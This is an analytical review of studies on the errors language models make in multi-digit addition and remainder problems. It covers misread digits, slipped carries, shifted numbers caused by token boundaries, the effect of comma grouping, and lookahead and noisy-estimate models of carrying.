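The paper defines a close answer as one nearer to the intended number than an error of 1 in the changed digit would be. Taken literally, this definition allows only exact answers for the units digit, so the 50% must include answers that are off by 1, as the paper's own example of a close answer does. The last column of the table therefore gives the share of random numbers from 0 to 999 within 100, 10 or 1 of the intended number.

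A random number would match the intended answer exactly in only 0.1% of cases. When the researchers instead shifted the activations along a straight line, following Zhu and colleagues, they got an exact match in less than 1% of cases. The 10–15% rate of exact matches is far above both, so the digit circles do affect which number the model writes. The close answers add strong evidence for the tens and units, but less for the hundreds, where almost one random number in five would count as close.

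However, the intervention failed to produce the exact number at least 85% of the time. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may hold several representations of a number, and that some information may have moved elsewhere before the third layer. They also tested only whole numbers. They multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, so the altered activations may differ greatly from any that occur in normal use.

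The intervention also provides limited evidence about wrong sums, because a model only has to copy a number to complete "375 + 0 =". The experiment shows that digit circles help Llama copy a number from the question to the answer, but it doesn't test how the model combines two digits or handles a carry.

### A misread digit or a slipped carry

Levy and Geva write that the errors look as if the model had misread a digit in the question, but this is hard to establish. In their example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, typical wrong answers are 823 and 633. The model could get 823 without misreading anything, by carrying a 1 out of the units instead of a 2. A carrying error is harder to reconcile with 633, because the tens column carries only a 1 into the hundreds, and losing it would make the answer 100 too low, not 200. Misreading 324 as 124 and adding correctly would give 633.

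The size of the multiple therefore helps show whether a missed carry caused the error. With two addends, a missed carry out of the units always gives an error of -10, so an error of -50 must have some other cause. With seven addends, the units can add up to 63 and the carry can be as large as 6, so leaving out the whole carry could give an error of -50. This is unlikely, because only about 1% of such sums have a carry of 5 out of the units. About 80% of the time, the error would be -20 or -30.

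The next table shows what different mistakes in the tens column would produce in sums of seven numbers, assuming random digits and three-digit answers.

| Mistake | Errors of exactly +10 or -10 | Errors with only one wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Tens digit of an addend misread as a random other digit | 20% | 63% |
| Tens digit of an addend misread as one higher or lower | 100% | 90% |
| Carry out of the units too large or too small by 1 | 100% | 90% |
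| Carry out of the units left out | about 6% | about 73% |
| Tens digit of the answer replaced at random | 20% | 100% |

The reported figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Every mistake in the table produces an error that is a multiple of ten, and a mixture of these mistakes, with or without mistakes in other columns, could easily leave about 80% of the wrong answers with a single wrong digit. It would help to know how many errors are exactly 10 in either direction and how many are 20 to 90, but the paper doesn't give those counts. Anyone could produce them, since Levy and Geva have released their code.

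Even if nearly all the errors were +10 or -10, we couldn't tell whether a carry was off by 1 or the model misread a digit as the one next to it. The model could plausibly misread digits this way if it stores them on a circle, where a little noise could turn a 4 into a 3 or a 5. But 9 and 0 are also neighbours on a circle, so if the model confused all neighbouring digits equally often, a tenth of these misreadings in the tens column would give errors of +90 or -90. A carry that is off by 1 could also cause such an error, but only if it turned a 9 in the answer into a 0, or the reverse, and the hundreds digit failed to change with it. Errors of 90 when the correct tens digit is neither 9 nor 0 would point to misreading.

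Checking whether some misreading could explain a particular error is not a useful test when there are many addends. For instance, the model could make an error of -50 by reading a single tens digit of 5 or more as 5 lower. With seven random tens digits, the chance that at least one is 5 or more is 99%.

A better test would use sums in which the units add up to less than 10, so the model has no carry to miss. If errors of -10 were as common on these sums as on others, missed carries couldn't be their main source. The comparison task comes close to this test, because comparing 121 with 171 requires no carrying, and Llama still got 3–8% of the pairs wrong. This suggests that the model sometimes mishandles a single digit even when it isn't adding. However, it may read both numbers correctly and compare them incorrectly.

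Other evidence makes it less likely that models misread numbers at the start. Kadlčík and colleagues found that the input embeddings contain accurate values. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* reports that the representations remain highly accurate across hidden states (the models' activations at later layers) and contexts, even though the models still make errors in their output. So if models do misread numbers, the fault probably lies in how later parts of the network read a digit that the activations still represent correctly.

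There is evidence of faulty carries in sums of more than two numbers. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. Wrong digits were commonly off by 1, which they attribute to carries that are too large or too small by 1. If the model misread a digit at random, the answer's digit in that column would be off by 1 (counting 9 and 0 as neighbours) only 22% of the time. But their explanation assumes that the model gets the raw column sums right, since a raw sum that was off by 1 would produce the same error. They say a separate check supports this assumption.

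Carrying also becomes harder as the number of addends grows. Baeumel and colleagues consider a rule that works out each carry from the neighbouring column alone. They calculate that it would get the first digit of the answer right 97% of the time with two addends but only 88% with four. We should therefore expect more carry errors in sums of seven numbers than in the two-number sums that most studies use.

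A third possible source of multiples of ten is a poor estimate of the answer's size, which can cause these errors even if the model reads every digit correctly and doesn't carry in the usual sense. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes numbers inside a model as combinations of waves. Fast waves, which repeat over short intervals such as every 10 numbers, can identify the units digit, while slow waves track approximate size. When the researchers removed the slow waves from some of the model's layers, its answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 and 100, but the units digit was still correct. When they removed the fast waves from other layers, all the errors were smaller than 6.

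The errors of Llama 3 8B are strong evidence against a pure value estimate, but not against a method that finds the units digit exactly and estimates the rest. Levy and Geva support their claim that the model represents digits separately with probes and an intervention. They have weaker evidence for their suggestion that it misreads those digits.

### Errors that are close in value

On remainder problems, models do make errors that cluster near the correct value. In the forum post *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?*, a user asked GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, for the remainder when each number from 970 to 1025 is divided by 57, and told it to answer with the number only.

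Dividing 1025 by 57 leaves a remainder of 56, because 17 × 57 = 969. GPT-4.1 gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%, but neither is possible, since the remainder can't be more than 56. The user pointed out that the model is unlikely to have learned an answer like this from its training text. The model did better on the lower numbers in the range, and its most likely answer was usually within 3 of the correct one. Random guesses between 0 and 56 would come that close only about 12% of the time.

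The user thought GPT-4.1's errors resembled an account of how Claude adds, in which one route estimates the size of the answer and another finds the last digit. The errors resemble only the first half of that account, because the last digit is usually wrong too.

The difference between the two tasks may explain this. A model can find the units digit of a sum from the units column alone. But in general, a number's units digit doesn't determine the units digit of its remainder after division by 57. For example, 60, 120 and 180 all end in 0, but their remainders are 3, 6 and 9. The model has to find the right multiple of 57 first, and an error there can change any digit of the answer.

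A close answer may also come from an exact calculation with a wrong intermediate result. Every number in this test lies between 969 and the next multiple of 57, so the correct remainder is always the number minus 969. If GPT-4.1 had subtracted 966 by mistake, it would have answered 59 for 1025 and 52 for 1018, which were its most likely answers. A fixed mistake would have made its answers for the lower numbers just as wrong, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it shows that a small error need not come from a noisy estimate.

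A commenter on the post found an error that looks even more like a slip in a procedure. When asked for 15 modulo 7, the small Google model Gemma-2-2B ranked 8 as the most likely answer and the correct answer, 1, as the second most likely. Subtracting 7 from 15 once leaves 8, but the calculation requires subtracting it twice.

The post covers only 56 questions with a single divisor, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. The user found that GPT-4o's errors on these questions looked similar to GPT-4.1's, apart from a cluster of wrong answers around 1000. In long sums, however, GPT-4o's errors were mostly multiples of ten. A model can therefore make digit-wise errors in one task and give wrong answers close in value to the correct one in another, so the pattern in its remainders is not evidence about how it adds.

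## Shifted numbers, slipped carries and token boundaries

Checking whether an error is a multiple of ten uses only one fact about a wrong answer. A more demanding test is to work out what answer a particular mistake would produce and check whether the model gave it. Brown and VanLehn required this kind of prediction before they would say that a pupil had a bug. The test is weak on short sums, because different mistakes often lead to the same number, but much stronger on long ones. If an answer to a 50-digit sum begins with the six digits that a particular mistake predicts, the odds against a coincidence are about a million to one.

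Bie and colleagues at Google applied this test in February 2026. They gave each model 10,000 random sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The two numbers in each sum had the same length.

### Rules for sorting wrong answers

An answer counts as a misalignment if its first six digits match those of the sum you get by shifting one of the numbers up to ten columns left or right before adding. For example, the correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Shifting the first number one column to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so any answer that begins with 567900 counts. Later digits don't have to match because the models tend to make further mistakes as they go on. Answers that merely repeat one of the two numbers are excluded.

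To find close-carry errors, the researchers compare the answer with the correct sum from left to right and stop at the first wrong digit. If that digit is 1 too high and the column to its right adds up to 9, the model seems to have carried when it shouldn't have. If the digit is 1 too low and the column to its right adds up to 10, the model seems to have missed a carry. Both count as close-carry errors, whatever digits follow.

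Some models also gave answers that ran on, occasionally for thousands of digits. An answer at least 50% longer than the correct one counts as a runaway error.

| Answer to 555555 + 123456 (correct: 679011) | Signed error | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5679006 | +4,999,995 | Misalignment | Begins with 567900 |
| 678011 | -1,000 | Close carry | Thousands digit 1 too low, and the hundreds add up to 10 |
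| 689011 | +10,000 | Close carry | Ten-thousands digit 1 too high, and the thousands add up to 9 |
| 679011011 | +678,332,000 | Runaway | Nine digits instead of six |
| 672011 | -7,000 | Other | Thousands digit 7 too low |

The misalignments would not show up in the share of errors that are multiples of ten. If the first number $A$ moves $s$ columns to the left, the signed error is $A(10^s - 1)$, which is a multiple of ten only when $A$ is. That is true of 10% of random numbers, and random answers would also produce errors that are multiples of ten 10% of the time.

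The close-carry rule doesn't always identify the column where the error began. For 147 + 255 = 402, the answers 302 and 392 both fit the rule, because the hundreds digit is 1 too low and the tens add up to 10 (4 + 5 plus the carried 1). A model that wrote 302 lost the carry out of the tens, but one that wrote 392 probably lost the carry out of the units, where 7 + 5 = 12 is not a close carry.

Coincidences explain very few of the matches. Each problem has at most 20 shifted sums, so a random answer would match the first six digits of one of them about 0.002% of the time. The close-carry rule is looser, since it relies on a single digit and the column beside it. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, so 19% of columns are close carries. The share is the same when a carry comes in, because 9 pairs add up to 8 and 10 add up to 9. An answer with one digit replaced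 at random would therefore pass the test about 2% of the time, and one with a random digit off by 1 would pass about 10% of the time.

We can roughly check these figures with the data. Across all models, 8,624 answers met the rule for misalignment, and 543 of them (6%) also met the rule for close carries. If those 543 are accidental matches, the close-carry rule picks up only a few percent of answers that are wrong for another reason.

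| Model | Released | Digits per token | Typical shift | Errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 1 | 1 column | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | up to 3 | 3 columns | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | up to 3 | 3 columns | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | up to 3 | not stated | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 1 | 1 column | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 1 | 1 column | 55.6% |

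Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments, so models with similar accuracy can fail in different ways.

Bie and colleagues found far more errors at column sums of exactly 9 and 10 than at any others. If a model missed carries regardless of the column sum, most of the missed carries would be in columns that add up to 11 or more, since only about 19% of carries come from columns that add up to exactly 10. Whatever produces the carry seems to work well when the sum is clearly on one side of the boundary between 9 and 10. Choosing between theories of why it fails near that boundary requires other evidence.

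These percentages mostly reflect long sums, because the models made most of their mistakes there. We can infer little from them about three-digit sums, where an answer would rarely be long enough to meet the misalignment rule.

### What a shift can mean

The six-digit rule can't distinguish a shifted number from a shortened one. If a model drops the final 6 from 123456 and adds 555555 + 12345, it gets 567900, the prefix that the rule counts as a misalignment. In a longer number, the missing digit could be anywhere after the first few, because losing it moves every digit to its left one column to the right. The answer's length and later digits might show what happened, but the models' further mistakes tend to corrupt those digits.

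Large shifts can also be confused with copying. If one number moves seven or more columns, the first six digits of the result are nearly always the first six digits of that number, so if a model began by copying the number and then wrote something else, its answer would count as misaligned. This probably affects few results, since the typical shifts were one or three columns.

The typical shift is one token wide in all five models for which it is stated. That is three columns for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and one column for the Gemini and Gemma models. We would expect this if a model missed a token when matching up the two numbers.

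In every model except GPT-5, the shift nearly always puts the second number too far to the right. Bie and colleagues suggest that this may reflect people's habit of writing the longer number first in a sum.

GPT-5's accuracy is further evidence that tokens matter. It was significantly higher when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that they split evenly into three-digit tokens. The misalignment rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all varied with a period of three digits. The models that read single digits showed no such period.

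It is less clear why the leftover token does harm. As in 8302080 + 3529456, an answer that is one digit longer than the numbers being added splits into groups that cover different columns from theirs. But this can't by itself explain why lengths that are multiples of three have an advantage, because about 60% of the answers in this test are one digit longer, whatever the length of the numbers.

Commas in the answers might explain it. They would group the answer's digits from the right, which matches the grouping in the question only when the number of digits is a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5 wrote commas, so this is a guess.

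The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so the comparison doesn't show that single-digit tokens prevent misalignment. Longer tokens may even help when the groups are regular, but the models also differ in size, training data and much else.

### Do carries slip independently?

A misalignment can ruin a whole answer, but a missed carry often changes only one digit. Bie and colleagues therefore asked whether a model might slip at each close carry independently, as if it were tossing a biased coin. If it slips with probability $p$ at each of $n$ close carries and makes no other mistakes, then

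$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{first slip after } i \text{ correct carries}) = p(1-p)^i$$

The paper's figure caption calls $p$ the probability of success, but the second formula is right only if $p$ is the probability of a slip. With $p = 5\%$ and $n = 15$, the model would get 46% of the sums right. It would make its first slip at the first close carry 5% of the time and at the fifteenth 2.4%.

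To test this, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They kept only the sums that the model got right or got wrong through a close-carry error. For each model, they chose the value of $p$ that matched the observed error rate, then compared the predicted positions of the first slip with the actual ones. The predictions often fit well, especially for Gemma 3 27B. They fit worse for several other models, which slipped less often than predicted at the last close carry, consistent with their generally higher accuracy on the lowest-order digits.

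Only the positions of the slips test the theory here, because the choice of $p$ guarantees that the predicted accuracy is right. Because $n$ is always 15, the test can't show whether accuracy falls as $(1-p)^n$ when the number of close carries changes. We also expect only about 430 of the 10,000 sums to have exactly 15 close carries, and the researchers excluded some of those.

We can work out what the theory predicts for other lengths. Each column has a 19% chance of being a close carry, regardless of the columns around it. Averaged over random sums of $d$ digits, the accuracy is therefore

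$$(1 - 0.19p)^d$$

If the slip rate is the same at every length and nothing else goes wrong, accuracy should decline exponentially. With $p = 5\%$, it would be 83% at 20 digits, 49% at 75 and 39% at 100.

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested addition on four 2025 models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet), alongside two other repetitive tasks. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high at first and then fell faster than an exponential curve. They conclude that errors at different positions are not independent.

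This doesn't directly contradict the result for close carries. The slip rate could be constant within sums of about 75 digits but lower in shorter ones, and a test with $n$ fixed at 15 would hardly detect that difference. Misalignments could also become more common as the numbers get longer. Hou and colleagues measured accuracy only by length, without counting close carries. They also put ten problems in each prompt, so some of the decline could come from the length of the whole reply.

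Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate per token fits poorly. They let the models reason before answering, so their results don't show how well a model adds without reasoning first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at ordinary addition varied erratically with the length of the numbers, but it declined smoothly when the prompt made the model split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a set procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for different lengths, which would be another reason why a single slip rate may not fit.

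*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) reports that other models' accuracy often drops for numbers of 4–6 digits and then recovers at 8–10 digits. A constant slip rate can't produce this recovery, because longer numbers have more close carries on average. Independent slips may therefore describe some models fairly well at a given length, but they don't explain how accuracy changes with length.

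### Regrouping the digits with commas

The models that Bie and colleagues compared differ in many ways besides their tokenisers. Singh and Strouse had earlier changed how digits were grouped within the same model, by adding commas so that the groups start from the right. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on numbers of seven to nine digits, with up to eight solved examples in the prompt.

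With eight examples, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. The test had only 90 sums, so GPT-3.5 went from 68 correct answers to 88. With one example, the gain was larger, from 68.5% to 95.6%.

Commas seem to help GPT-3.5 by grouping the digits rather than by making numbers look more like those in its training data. The model did about as well when the researchers replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, and a number like 8#302#080 is surely rare in ordinary text.

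Commas also add tokens, and the extra forward passes could themselves help the network. To test this explanation, Singh and Strouse put separators in the wrong places, as in 830,208,0, which adds as many tokens to the question as proper commas but keeps the original grouping. They also tried extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change brought accuracy close to its level with proper commas, and the misplaced separators often lowered it. In some cases the model seemed to "correct" the odd-looking numbers by adding zeros to the end.

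When GPT-3.5 was given the sum without commas and prompted to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The model can evidently regroup the digits when it writes them out, but it doesn't do so reliably within a forward pass. It gained much less when it wrote only the answer with commas, without repeating the problem. Accuracy therefore depends on how the model receives the numbers as well as how it writes the answer.

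Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained small networks to add three-digit numbers, with either one token per digit or one token per number, and varied this separately for the question and the answer. They report that networks with the same answer format learned in similar ways, whatever the format of the question. But the final accuracies, averaged over the five best networks of each kind, are less clear-cut:

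| Numbers in the question | Answer in single digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| One token each | 98.6% | 85.3% |

When the answer was a single token, the format of the question made a difference of nearly 14 percentage points. The experiment also couldn't produce the problem that Singh and Strouse studied, because no number had more than three digits and so the groups of digits in the question and the answer could never cover different columns.

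### The wrong fourth digit

To find out which sums caused the trouble, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 another 1,300 problems. In 900 of them, the answer was as long as at least one of the numbers being added. The model got 94% of these right when the numbers were written without commas. In the other 400, a final carry made the answer longer than both numbers, and accuracy fell to 8.25%, or 33 correct answers. Two replies had the wrong length or no valid answer. The remaining 365 all had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

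In the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, an answer like 11871536 would fit this pattern. Each token of the correct answer needs digits from different parts of the question, which the model receives as 830 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6:

| Token of the answer | Where its digits come from, apart from carries |
|---|---|
| 118 | The first two digits of 830 and 352 |
| 315 | The last digit of 830 and 352, then the first two digits of 208 and 945 |
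| 36 | The last digit of 208 and 945, then 0 and 6 |

The fourth digit, the 3 in 315, is the first for which the model must go back to a pair of tokens it has already used.

Singh and Strouse didn't expect such a regular pattern. They note that cognitive scientists often treat stereotyped errors as evidence of systematic processing, and they think the pattern strongly suggests that the model uses an algorithm rather than loosely matching each problem to similar ones from its training.

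GPT-3.5 often got every digit right except the fourth. This pattern is hard to explain by loose matching, because similar sums would differ from the correct one in various places. Estimating the value of the whole answer doesn't explain it any better, because an estimate would get the first digits right but be unreliable in all the later ones. So the errors have structure, and where it appears depends on the tokens.

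These errors don't show that the model was following a faulty rule. When a pupil follows one, we can predict the wrong digit itself, but here we can predict only its position. The wrong digits were spread fairly evenly, though errors of 1 were slightly more common. The model got 33 of 400 answers right, and we'd expect about 40, give or take 6, if it had guessed the fourth digit and got everything else right.

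The probabilities that GPT-3.5 assigned to its possible second tokens also suggest that it was guessing. Singh and Strouse measured their entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more options. It was at least 2.07 for wrong answers and 2.06 for correct ones, about the entropy of a choice between eight equally likely tokens. A random fourth digit would give 2.30. GPT-3.5 was apparently lucky even when it got the answer right. Singh and Strouse suggest that it may get the last two digits of the token right and guess the first.

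Several methods could leave that digit undetermined. Suppose the model adds the tokens in pairs, which gives 830 + 352 = 1182 and 208 + 945 = 1153. It can write 118 from the first total. The next token should be 315, where the 3 is the sum of the leftover 2 and the leading 1 of the second total. If the model loses the leftover 2, it can still get the 15 right but can't determine the digit before it. This would happen whether the model calculated the two totals digit by digit or recalled them from a memorised table of three-digit sums, so the fourth-digit error can't show which it did.

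The explanation is also incomplete. The seventh digit, the 3 in 36, depends on a leftover digit in the same way, so it should be wrong about as often, but Singh and Strouse report that it was wrong only some of the time. Something about the second token must make it harder to get right than the third, but the errors don't show what that is.

### Errors of 1 at the end of a token

Nearly all the remaining mistakes were instead off by 1 in a single digit. With commas, GPT-3.5 got 25 of the 1,300 sums wrong, and 24 of those errors were of this kind. Without commas, it missed 56 of the 900 sums whose answer had no more digits than the longer number being added, and 53 of those errors were too. In 75 of these 77 cases, the wrong digit was the last one in its token. If errors of 1 were equally likely in every digit, only about a third would fall in that position.

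A carry from the next token changes a token's last digit first, so faulty carries between tokens would explain this well. If that is the cause, GPT-3.5 probably handled carries within a token reliably. A slightly noisy estimate of each token's value could also produce errors of 1, since it might turn 315 into 316. The error rate in the answer's last token would distinguish these explanations, because that token receives no carry. Faulty carries would leave it intact, while noisy estimates would affect it as often as the other tokens. The paper doesn't say how many of the errors were in the last token.

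In each of these cases, the correct token was the model's second choice, and the top two choices held most of the probability. GPT-3.5 had therefore narrowed the answer mostly to two neighbouring values, whereas it was close to guessing the fourth digit in the longer answers. The same model made two kinds of error on the same task, one that looks like a slipped carry and another that looks like missing information.

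Singh and Strouse found no clear link between accuracy and the number of carries in a sum. This is consistent with the later finding about close carries, because most carries aren't close. A sum of two eight-digit numbers has about 1.5 close carries on average. The result may also depend on the task and the model. Bolton and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3.5 models from 2026 fell as the number of carries rose, but they tested multiplication.

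### Later models

The June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 did as badly without commas as the first version. The gap between results with and without commas was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. The models still had the most trouble when the answer had more digits than either number. Singh and Strouse assume that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4, and suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward grouping of digits. OpenAI had not published the size of either model.

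GPT-5 groups digits the same way as these models, and in tests by Bie and colleagues, its accuracy still varied with the length of the last token. They did not report whether it also gets the fourth digit wrong.

No published study seems to apply the same rules to the leading models released since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The closest recent work on addition, by Wen and colleagues, concerns Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model from 2025.

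Newer models may also make too few mistakes on short problems to analyse. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal online test, models multiply seven pairs of numbers five times each, from 12 × 12 up to two nine-digit numbers. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The test doesn't include addition, but an error analysis of such models would probably need much longer sums than the seven- to nine-digit ones that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

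## Why carries go wrong

A model that writes a sum from left to right has to work out each carry before it writes the digits that produce it. According to Baeumel and colleagues, it does this using only the next column. According to Wen and colleagues, it makes a slightly noisy estimate of everything to the right and rounds the estimate down. Both accounts predict mistakes at close carries. Bie and colleagues found many such mistakes in the leading models, but their counts can't be used to choose between the two accounts.

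### Looking one column ahead

To write the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, it is enough to see that the tens add up to 13. They produce a carry whatever happens in the units. In 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. Baeumel and colleagues propose that models don't look that far, and that in such cases they pick one of the possible carries at random. For column $i$, the rule chooses between

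$$\left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1} + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where $t_{i-1}$ is the raw column sum of the next column to the right, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest carry that could enter that column. With two numbers $c_{\max}$ is 1, so the two options differ only when the raw column sum is 9.

The researchers calculate that this rule is 97% accurate by assuming that all 19 possible raw column sums are equally likely. With random digits, a tenth of columns add up to 9, so the rule would be right about 95% of the time. They call the rule an upper bound on the accuracy of models that write one digit per token, but Gemma 2 9B exceeds both figures, with 98.8% of hundreds digits right on 5,000 sums.

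A sharper test used 100 sums of each of five types. The table shows the percentage of hundreds digits that each model got right. It combines results from the first version of the paper, which tested Gemma 7B, and the later version, which tested two Gemma 2 models instead.

| Type of sum | Example | Rule | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
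| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50 | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 |

All four models did worst on the two types of sum where following the rule means guessing, but they still did much better than guessing. A model that ignored the units couldn't tell these two types apart, so it would average 50% across them. Any bias towards carrying would raise its score on one type and lower it equally on the other. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma 2 9B averaged 87%, while guessing would rarely score above 57% on 200 sums.

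Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B tends to carry when unsure. That would explain its 94% accuracy on the cascading carries, but Gemma would then fail most of the sums that have no carry, and it got 80% of those right. These models must be using some information from the units digits, but unreliably.

The wrong answers differ somewhat from what the rule implies. Suppose a model misses the cascading carry in 246 + 155 = 401 and writes 3 first. For the tens digit, the next column is the units, which clearly carry, so under the rule the model would write 0 and end up with 301. Models tend to write 391 instead. When they add an unneeded carry in 256 + 142 = 398, they tend to write 400, not 498. The researchers think that after a wrong first digit, a model writes later digits that bring the number close to the correct result.

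This makes signed errors harder to interpret, because a wrong carry into the hundreds can lead to errors that look unrelated. If the correct sum is 401, it can lead to 391, which is off by -10 and is what a pupil who forgot the carry from the units would write. If the correct sum is 398, it can lead to 400, which is off by +2 and looks like a value estimate.

### Evidence from inside the models

Baeumel and colleagues arrived at the rule by training probes on the activations from which a model produces the hundreds digit. They trained the probes on 4,500 sums to predict all three digits of the answer, and tested them on another 500. In Mistral and Gemma 2, the probes predicted the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing.

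The researchers take this as evidence that the models ignore the units at that point. But the hundreds digit depends on whether the units carry, not on the units digit of the answer. An answer can end in 3 because the units add up to 3 or because they add up to 13, so a model could keep track of the carry and discard the digit. A probe for the carry itself would have been a better test.

They also intervened in Gemma 2 9B, in which earlier work had identified neurons that deal with the tens digit. They gave the model 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry, and replaced the activity of those neurons with their activity on 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens carry. Across 200 such pairs of sums, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

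So the tens column does supply carry information to the hundreds, which is good evidence for half of the account. The intervention didn't test the other half, that the units column supplies none.

Llama 3 needs separate treatment because it writes three digits at a time. On three-digit sums, the 8B model correctly answered all 200 whose tens digits add up to 9, including those with a cascading carry. So at least some models can follow a carry across two columns in one forward pass. To see what happens between tokens, the researchers used six-digit sums, where the model has to write the thousands digit before it reaches the second token.

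The larger Llama 3 70B got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of sums with a carry straight from the hundreds, and 48% of sums where that carry cascaded from the tens. This order fits the rule, but the rule doesn't explain why the model got this digit wrong in about a fifth of the sums without carries. The test also left out sums whose hundreds digits add up to 9 with no carry from the tens, so we can't tell from it whether the model was guessing or missing cascading carries.

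### Adding more than two numbers

With more numbers to add, the next column settles fewer cases. For four numbers, up to 3 can come in from the units, so the rule has to guess whenever the raw sum of the tens ends in 7, 8 or 9. In general, with $k$ numbers (up to ten) and random digits, it has to guess in a share $(k-1)/10$ of cases and gets half of those wrong. Its accuracy is therefore

$$1 - \frac{k-1}{20}$$

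which is slightly lower than the figures in the paper, for the reason given earlier. The next table compares this with the digit-by-digit results for three-digit numbers, again in percent.

| Numbers added | Rule, hundreds digit | Mistral 7B, hundreds | Gemma 7B, hundreds | Mistral 7B, units | Gemma 7B, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 94.6 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| 3 | 90 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 75.3 |
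| 4 | 85 | 79.2 | 83.4 | 64.0 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 80 | 72.3 | 80.4 | 49.4 | 39.9 |

The hundreds digits follow the prediction fairly closely, which Baeumel and colleagues treat as further evidence for the rule. The units digits are harder to explain. No carry enters the units, so a short lookahead can't cause errors there, but with three or more numbers both models got the units wrong more often than the hundreds. Some of these errors may follow from an earlier wrong digit, as in 400 for 398. It seems more likely that the models also have trouble adding a column of three or more digits, in which case the match for the hundreds may be partly a coincidence.

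Llama 3 8B shows a different pattern. When adding four numbers, it got 95.9% of the units digits and 91.7% of the hundreds digits right, but only 63.5% of the tens. Nothing carries into the units, so a one-column lookahead should be enough for the tens, and the errors in that column don't come from carries that start too far away.

These figures can also be used to estimate what share of Llama's errors were multiples of ten, which Levy and Geva didn't report. Llama got 40.5% of the four-number sums wrong in this test, and answers with a wrong units digit make up at most 4.1 of those percentage points. So at least about 90% of its errors were multiples of ten.

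### Rounding a noisy estimate

Wen and colleagues start from a different way of writing the carry. For column $i$, they divide the raw column sum of the next column by 10, the one after that by 100, and so on, and add the results:

$$v_i = \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} + \frac{t_{i-2}}{100} + \frac{t_{i-3}}{1000} + \dots, \qquad c_i = \lfloor v_i \rfloor$$

The carry potential $v_i$ is the sum of the parts of the numbers to the right of a column, divided by that column's place value. In 123 + 392 + 136, the parts to the right of the hundreds column are 23, 92 and 36, which add up to 151. The carry potential for the hundreds is therefore 1.51, and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1.

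Their hypothesis is that the model holds this quantity with some random noise before rounding. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the carry comes out wrong when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. Let $\delta$ be the part of $v_i$ after the decimal point. Then

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

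where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The first term covers carries that come out too small and the second covers carries that come out too large. Errors should be common when $v_i$ is close to a whole number and rare halfway between two.

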